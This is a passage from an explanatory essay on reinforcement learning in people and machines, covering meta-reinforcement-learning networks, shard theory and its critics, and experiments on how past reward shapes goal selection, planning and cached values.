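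A sensible statistician would need about five failures before switching arms. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and there is initially a 1 in 50 chance that someone has swapped them. Each failure on the left is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the arms have been swapped. After four failures, the probability of a swap is about 38%. After five, it is about 59%, so switching to the right arm becomes the better choice.

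Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, built networks of this type and gave them a version of the two-step task. Each first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time, and the chances of reward changed occasionally. The researchers trained the networks with a model-free method, then froze their connections. After a reward that followed a rare transition, the networks tended to switch their first choice, as a planner would. In the network they examined in detail, the prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free one.

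They propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in this way, so that slow model-free learning builds a second, faster learner in the brain. If so, interfering with dopamine signals during early training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later result that fits this idea. In a task where the better option changed from time to time, learning across sessions depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on the activity passing through those connections.

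#### Did the networks plan?

An earlier paper on the same idea, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), found a similar pattern in the two-step task but warned that Akam and colleagues had shown other ways to produce it. The 2018 paper ruled out one model-free alternative with a more detailed analysis of earlier trials. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, then compared several families of algorithm with the choices of networks they had trained themselves. Planning algorithms and "latent-state" algorithms, which estimate which side is currently good, fit best. But only the latent-state algorithms matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and networks with more training resembled these algorithms more closely.

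The networks may therefore have learned to recognise two situations and respond to each, without predicting where their choices would lead. That weakens the claim that model-free training had produced a planner, but not Gwern's broader point that such training can produce a learner much more flexible than the method used to train it.

#### What the learned algorithm pursues

Gwern goes further, concluding that the program with a memory has reward as its target. But once the designers have frozen the program, reward no longer trains it. The program only receives an input that indicates which choices led to reward. Wang and colleagues note that this input need not be the reward itself. Anything that reliably accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice.

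If a network received the taste of juice as an input during training, its designers could later freeze it and separate the taste from the training signal. The network would go wherever it had recently tasted juice. It would behave flexibly and might pass for a planner, but it would be following the juice, much as Pope and Turner's juice drinker does. Model-free training can thus produce a system that responds intelligently to changes in the world but does not pursue the training signal.

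People's brains keep learning. If juice stopped producing a reward signal, further learning could slowly change what a person looked for, at a speed that again depends on the learning rule.

### Old ideas under a new name

A common complaint about shard theory is that it renames existing ideas. One reviewer wrote that almost none of its true claims were original, and that most were already in work on the brain as a prediction machine or on minds made up of many agents. The reviewer added that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. Another reader counted it in the theory's favour that it resembles an account of how the lamprey, a simple fish, selects its actions. In that account, different brain regions make competing bids for action and the strongest bid wins.

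Turner found these reactions discouraging, partly because people who claimed to have known it all along did not seem to him to understand it. Many researchers already thought of a trained network as a set of rules of thumb, but he says his idea was that simple rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He later reported finding several situation-dependent shards in a program trained to solve mazes, which is evidence that shards can exist, though not that people have them.

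The ideas could be true without being new, but a lack of content would be a more serious problem. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises this worry about the idea of a shard. If a shard is just whatever reward has strengthened, an agent trained by reward has shards almost by definition. In the essay, surprising and testable predictions about such agents prove hard to derive. The essay argues that the theory is more informative about people, because nobody knows for certain that people learn this way.

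Pope and Turner tried to show that their theory can't explain every conceivable behaviour. They imagined someone claiming that people become timid near tall sunflowers. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because few people have a history of rewards that would link sunflowers with timidity. But if psychologists found this effect, a supporter could probably think of a suitable history, perhaps one involving being small as a child. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, a researcher would have to record people's rewards first and use them to predict behaviour before observing it.

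### Results that do not fit

#### Pigeons and sunk costs

People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Shard theory can explain this, since the shards that favour the project are most active while a person is working on it. Pope and Turner acknowledge that one experiment with pigeons seems to contradict their explanation. They say that they may have applied the theory wrongly, and that no single theory is likely to account for every reported bias.

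Other experiments on pigeons are easier to reconcile with the theory. Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost*, trained eight pigeons to peck 30 times at one colour or 15 times at another for grain. They then interrupted the birds partway through the 30 pecks and let them finish or switch to the other colour. After 10 pecks, finishing took 20 more and switching took only 15, but the birds finished 44% of the time. This was only just significantly more than the 31% or so that the researchers estimated for unbiased birds, which would sometimes misjudge the numbers.

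*Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* found no sunk cost bias in pigeons without relevant experience of the two options. After certain kinds of training, some birds began to prefer the option that needed more work. A theory in which past rewards shape biases would predict this, but so would almost any theory of learning. The study was also small and preliminary.

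#### Salt, newborns and hindsight

The rats that approached the salt lever are a bigger problem, because no past reward had taught them to seek salt. A reader raised this in a comment on Pope and Turner's essay, along with how hormones prepare a mother to care for her first newborn. A defender of the theory conceded that hard-wired mechanisms predict both better than learning from reward and prediction alone. Supporters could add such mechanisms to the theory, but each addition would leave less of human motivation for shards to explain.

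Adults also learn from mistakes in a way the theory does not explain well. A woman may realise at 50 that she was unkind to a friend at 20, and behave differently from then on, although she was never punished for it. *Shard Theory* counts this among its largest unsolved problems. The brain's primitive reward circuits can't understand what she has realised, so they should not be able to assign blame any better than when she was young. *Shard Theory* suggests that shards might learn to influence which thoughts the brain practises, but admits that this is not much of an explanation.

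#### Animals and adults

One contributor to a 2026 discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, concluded that shard theory is a better theory of animals than of adult people. They argued that intelligence and reflection can make a person's aims more coherent, and can even lead the person to treat reward as the aim.

The theory's supporters expect some of this change. They think shards that can plan gain influence over simpler ones because they can keep a person out of situations that activate the simpler shards. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may avoid the supermarket's sweets aisle because chocolate is hard to resist once she sees it. If she succeeds often enough, her wish to be healthy will also guide her in unfamiliar shops and at unfamiliar meals. Her health shard is then hard to distinguish from a goal.

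## Learned goals carried out by planning

A woman who wants to be healthy may cycle to work in summer and swim in winter, and if her pool closes she looks for another. She keeps changing her actions to reach the same outcome. According to the third description of people, much of human choice works this way. Past reward determines which outcomes come to mind as goals in a given situation and how attractive they are. The person then plans how to reach the goal they have adopted.

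Unlike a reward maximiser, this woman would keep exercising even if she knew it no longer produced the reward signal, at least until further learning made the goal less attractive.

On the third description, a person adopts a goal and then judges actions by whether they lead to it, even in places where reward has never trained her. This overlaps a lot with the shard description. An adult fits both if her juice shard leads her to use her knowledge of the town to find an open shop. But a shard can also be a reflex that represents no outcome, and several shards can influence the same plan.

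*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) similarly distinguishes selecting a goal from pursuing it, and proposes that people value things differently in the two states. Someone deciding whether to run a marathon might weigh sore knees and lost weekends against the pride of finishing. Once she has started training, she may think mostly about what will help her finish.

### Too many goals to compare

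In the laboratory, the experimenter usually supplies the goal. Kool and colleagues point out that a participant in the two-step task has only six states to plan towards, whereas a person in everyday life could adopt an enormous number of goals. People don't have time to work out what each goal would bring. Kool and colleagues suggest that people instead store a value for pursuing a particular goal in a particular kind of situation, and look it up.

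Their example is a journalist who covers different news every day. The goals hardly vary: find out what has happened, talk to the editor, get interviews, write a draft. Getting interviews is worthwhile every day, so a cached value is good enough for choosing that goal. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident, so the journalist has to plan how to get each interview.

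### Strengthening a goal without reaching it

Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), using several modified versions of the two-step task. One version has four possible first choices, numbered 1 to 4, and the participant sees two of them on each trial. Choices 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, and choices 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Every choice also has the same small chance of leading to a green screen.

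On the critical trials, the participant lands on green. Suppose she picks 1, presumably to reach blue, but gets green and wins 5 points there. On the next trial she sees 3 and 4. Three kinds of learner would react differently:

| What the learner relies on | Effect of the 5 points | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | Raises the value of green, which is equally likely after every choice | No preference |
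| Cached values of actions | Raises the value of 1, which is not on the screen | No preference |
| Cached values of goals, with planning to reach them | Raises the value of aiming for blue | 3, because it usually leads to blue |

If aiming for blue and aiming for red both start with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the 5 points raise the value of aiming for blue to 0.5. With a β of 1 in the softmax formula, the chance of picking 3 rises from 50% to 62%.

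Kool and colleagues report that participants in several experiments behaved like the learner in the bottom row. In his dissertation, *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) concludes that people keep setting goals that have brought rewards, even when they know those rewards are irrelevant to the present situation.

The participant never reached blue on the critical trial. A learner that credited the screens it had visited would have credited green, so the reward seems to have strengthened her decision to aim for blue. Alternatively, she may have come to think of 1 and 3 as the same kind of choice, and the reward for one spread to the other without involving any goal. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by announcing that 3 now leads to red and 4 to blue. Someone with a strengthened goal should switch to 4, while someone who had merely grouped the choices should still favour 3.

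Even if Cushman and Morris's interpretation is right, the experiments don't show that anyone wanted the blue screen for its own sake. Participants presumably wanted the points, and the blue screen was a means of getting them. A reward maximiser with limited time could also store values for goals as a shortcut. The experiments are good evidence about how people select goals, but they don't settle whether people ultimately aim at anything other than reward.

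### Why the ordinary two-step task misses this

In the original task, each first choice usually leads to a different pair of options, so choosing an action and choosing a goal look the same. Suppose a participant aims for the pink pair, picks A, makes a rare transition to blue and gets a coin. If the coin strengthens her goal of reaching pink, she uses her knowledge of the transitions and picks A again. A cached value for A would have led to the same choice. The standard analysis therefore counts her choice towards the repetition score, although she planned how to reach pink on both trials.

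The same person would look like a planner in the redesigned task with two pairs of spaceships. There she always reaches the planet she aimed for, so a reward strengthens the goal of going to that planet. When the other pair of ships appears, she picks the one that flies there. Learned goals could account for some of the rise in w between the original task and the redesigned one. This is speculation, since the tasks differ in many other ways, but a low w in the original task is compatible with a lot of planning.

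### Which options come to mind

Past reward may also narrow the list of actions a person considers. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish they had thought of, including those they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how suitable it was that night.

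Of the dishes that came to mind for the 185 people in the analysis, 66% were rated above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%. General liking was about three times as strong a predictor as suitability of whether a dish came to mind. The researchers conclude from all the experiments that people generate options by cached value and then choose among them by working out which suits the occasion.

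People may not remember everything that crossed their minds. The dishes they like best are probably also the ones they cook most often, so some dishes in this experiment may have come to mind simply because people cook them often. Still, the results are hard to explain if people search through all the possibilities with the evening's restrictions in mind.

Morris and colleagues also used simulations to show why this arrangement would be useful. Their simulated chooser had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action took 1 unit, and performing one took 25. A chooser that evaluated every action would choose perfectly but could act only once. One that relied entirely on cached values could act 41 times but would often choose badly. When the cached values were imperfect guides, choosers earned the most by using them to pick between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluating only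 those.

### After the rewards stop

If reward makes goals habitual, the effect should outlast the reward. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested this with 86 people. Participants watched a cloud of moving shapes, and on each trial a symbol indicated whether to judge the main colour, the main shape or the direction of movement. For each person, correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the other two. After six blocks of trials and a short break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing they could no longer win anything.

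They were still more accurate and slightly faster on the rule that had paid well. The gain in accuracy was small, so someone who got 74% right on the other rules would get about 77% right on this one.

The researchers also expected the habit to make people less flexible, but most of the evidence contradicted this. People took no longer to switch away from the well-paid rule than to switch between the other two. While rewards were available, people were slower to apply a poorly paid rule when it alternated with the well-paid one, but this difference disappeared once the rewards stopped. Reward apparently made one goal easier to carry out without making the others harder.

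The symbol told participants which rule to follow, so the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal, not which goal they would have chosen. It also covered only minutes, and a woman who has exercised for ten years might find her goal much harder to drop.

### Planning that trains cached values

So far, planning has been used to pursue goals set by cached values, but it can also change those values. In Dyna, a method Richard Sutton proposed for computers in 1990, a program learns a model of its world and uses it in spare moments to simulate experiences. A model-free learner then learns from these as if they had happened. If the driver who has moved house spends an evening imagining the old left turn and the dark house it leads to, the turn's cached value could fall before he next reaches the junction.

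Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) that looked for such learning in people. Participants learned that choice A led to one place and choice B to another, and then that A brought more reward than B. Next they practised in those two places, without choosing between A and B, and learned that the place after B now gave more reward. Finally they chose between A and B again, after being told that only this choice would count.

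An ordinary model-free learner would still prefer A, because it has had no new experience of choosing A. A planner who followed the instruction would ignore the later places and also prefer A. But participants shifted towards B, as they would if they had mentally linked the first choice to what they had since learned about the places.

The timing of the effect supports this explanation. A distracting task during practice in the later places reduced the shift towards B, while a short rest before the final choices increased it. The same distraction during the final choices made no difference, although it should have interfered with any planning done then. People seem to have revised the values earlier and looked them up when they chose.

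### When the goal supplies the reward

Planning could also train habits by adding rewards of its own. Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, propose that a planner estimates how good each state is and gives the model-free learner an extra reward or penalty after every step:

pseudo-reward = γ × planned value of the new state − planned value of the old state

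Here γ is a number just below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the learner is on a maze square with a planned value of 0.80. A step towards the exit takes it to a square worth 0.842, so the pseudo-reward is 0.95 × 0.842 − 0.80, or about 0. A step away takes it to a square worth 0.76, so the pseudo-reward is 0.95 × 0.76 − 0.80, or −0.078. The learner gets an immediate penalty for the wrong step instead of discovering the mistake much later.

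An existing theorem guarantees that pseudo-rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best. Their total over a journey depends only on where the learner starts and finishes, so it can't collect extra pseudo-reward by walking back and forth. In a simulated maze whose exit was 24 steps away, a learner with accurate pseudo-rewards could find the shortest route on its first attempt and needed less computing time than Dyna.

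Krueger and Griffiths suggest that guilt may serve this function in people. A dieter enjoys a slice of pie but feels guilty afterwards, and the guilt slightly weakens the habit of eating pie. They tested the method only in simulations, so their idea about guilt is a conjecture.

If this idea is right, it complicates the argument that people pursue goals for the sake of reward. The dieter feels guilty because she wants to lose weight, so part of the signal that trains her depends on a goal she already has. The idea resembles the theory that reward is progress towards a set point, except that here the planner calculates the progress.

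Goals set by instruction are a cleaner case. Suppose an experimenter tells a volunteer that a star counts as a hit and a circle as a miss, but pays her the same whatever happens. The star has never brought her anything. If she still learns to make the choices that produce stars, the instruction has turned the star into a reward. Ballard and colleagues cite McDougle, Collins and others (2021) to support the view that attaining a goal acts as a reinforcer, as money and food do. The spaceship experiment by Held and colleagues also suggests this, because points guided the students' choices even though scoring well earned them no course credit.

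A defender of reward maximisation can reply that the volunteer enjoys being right, or wants to please the experimenter, and that the star merely gives her a chance to do so. This may well be true, but then the reward value of an outcome can depend on a goal she adopted a minute ago, so a researcher can't list what she finds rewarding without first finding out what she is trying to do.

### Short searches that end in a stored value

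People may also plan a few steps ahead and then rely on a cached value, as expert chess players do. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads. The first passes a bakery, worth 1, and ends at a junction with a cached value of 4, for a total of 5. The second passes nothing of interest and ends at a junction with a cached value of 6. A driver who looks one step ahead takes the second road.

Suppose she has heard that the bridge beyond the second junction is closed, so that the junction is now worth only 2. A one-step search still gives 6, because it stops before the bridge and relies on the outdated cached value. A two-step search includes the bridge and gives 2, so she takes the first road. She knew about the closure in both cases, but it affected her choice only when her search reached the bridge.

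Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) added a third step to the two-step task to look for signs that people plan a short way ahead and then rely on cached values (*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*). According to Kool and colleagues, people's choices looked model-based with respect to the second step and model-free with respect to the third, which is what this strategy would produce. Under time pressure, their choices looked model-free with respect to both.

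If people stop searching that early, even a careful career plan can depend on a stored value that has been wrong for years.

### Is a goal anything more than a value?

The third description may be so flexible that it can fit any behaviour. An observer can invent a goal for any action, and a theorist can attach cached values to actions, goals, options or the ends of searches as the data require. Kool and colleagues share this worry, writing that one may reasonably fear theorists are "gleefully manufacturing theories to accommodate each new piece of data".

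Some versions do make testable predictions. Ballard and colleagues predicted that a goal habit would reduce flexibility, but found no reliable sign of reduced flexibility once the rewards had stopped. Morris found that people did not form habits of this kind when selecting planned sequences of key presses, so reward evidently doesn't train every mental operation in the same way. Kool and colleagues predict that higher stakes will make people search further ahead and rely less on habitual goals. If higher stakes had neither effect in a task where planning increased reward, that would be evidence against their account.

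The word "goal" is also a problem, because researchers use it to mean different things. *What's the Goal?* notes that the field has no agreed definition, and lists meanings including a desired state, a course of action extended over time, something like a habit, a reward function and a set of task rules. If a goal is a reward function, saying that someone pursues a learned goal just means that they maximise some reward.

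If a goal is a desired state that a person has adopted, the word does add something. On Cushman and Morris's green screen, the reward changed the value of aiming for a state that the participant had not reached, which is different from changing the value of the state she was in. People may also stay with a goal after a better one has appeared. *Building momentum*, a 2025 account of how people persist with long-term goals, describes a chooser that first decides whether to keep its current goal and then selects an action to serve it:

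chance of keeping the goal = 1 / (1 + exp[−(switching cost + tendency to stay + β × advantage of the current goal)])

Suppose another goal is better than the current one by 0.2, β is 5, and the switching cost and the tendency to stay add up to 1.5. The chooser then has a 62% chance of keeping its current goal, compared with 27% if the choice depended on the values alone. In this procedure, the chooser also reports its goal every third round. Researchers could ask people for such reports and compare them with the goals inferred from their choices.

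This is weaker evidence for goals than it may appear. *Building momentum* compares models that differ in how they value goals, but all of them choose a goal before an action, so one of them could fit best even if people had no separate stage for choosing goals. A more demanding test would include a model without that stage but with a bonus for continuing as before.

Finally, some of what looks like planning may be routine learned from others. The journalist's editor may have taught her whom to ring first and what to do if they don't answer. She would then respond sensibly to most obstacles without working anything out. Unfamiliar obstacles are a better test of whether someone is planning. Wood and colleagues retell the story of a professor who walks to his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation, and then heads for another door. Habit took him to the wrong place, and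 he still had the goal of getting inside. Most people have tried another door before, though, so even this response may be routine.

Laboratory tasks are better at excluding routine because they can use associations that participants have never met, such as which Tibetan character leads to which coloured box. In the experiment by Gläscher and colleagues, most people made good choices before any choice had earned them money, when they had no rewarded routine to follow and no one to copy. People can therefore plan towards a goal they have only just acquired. To test this for goals such as health or a career, researchers would need to record what someone wants, change the usual means of getting it, and see whether the person finds a way that nobody has shown them.
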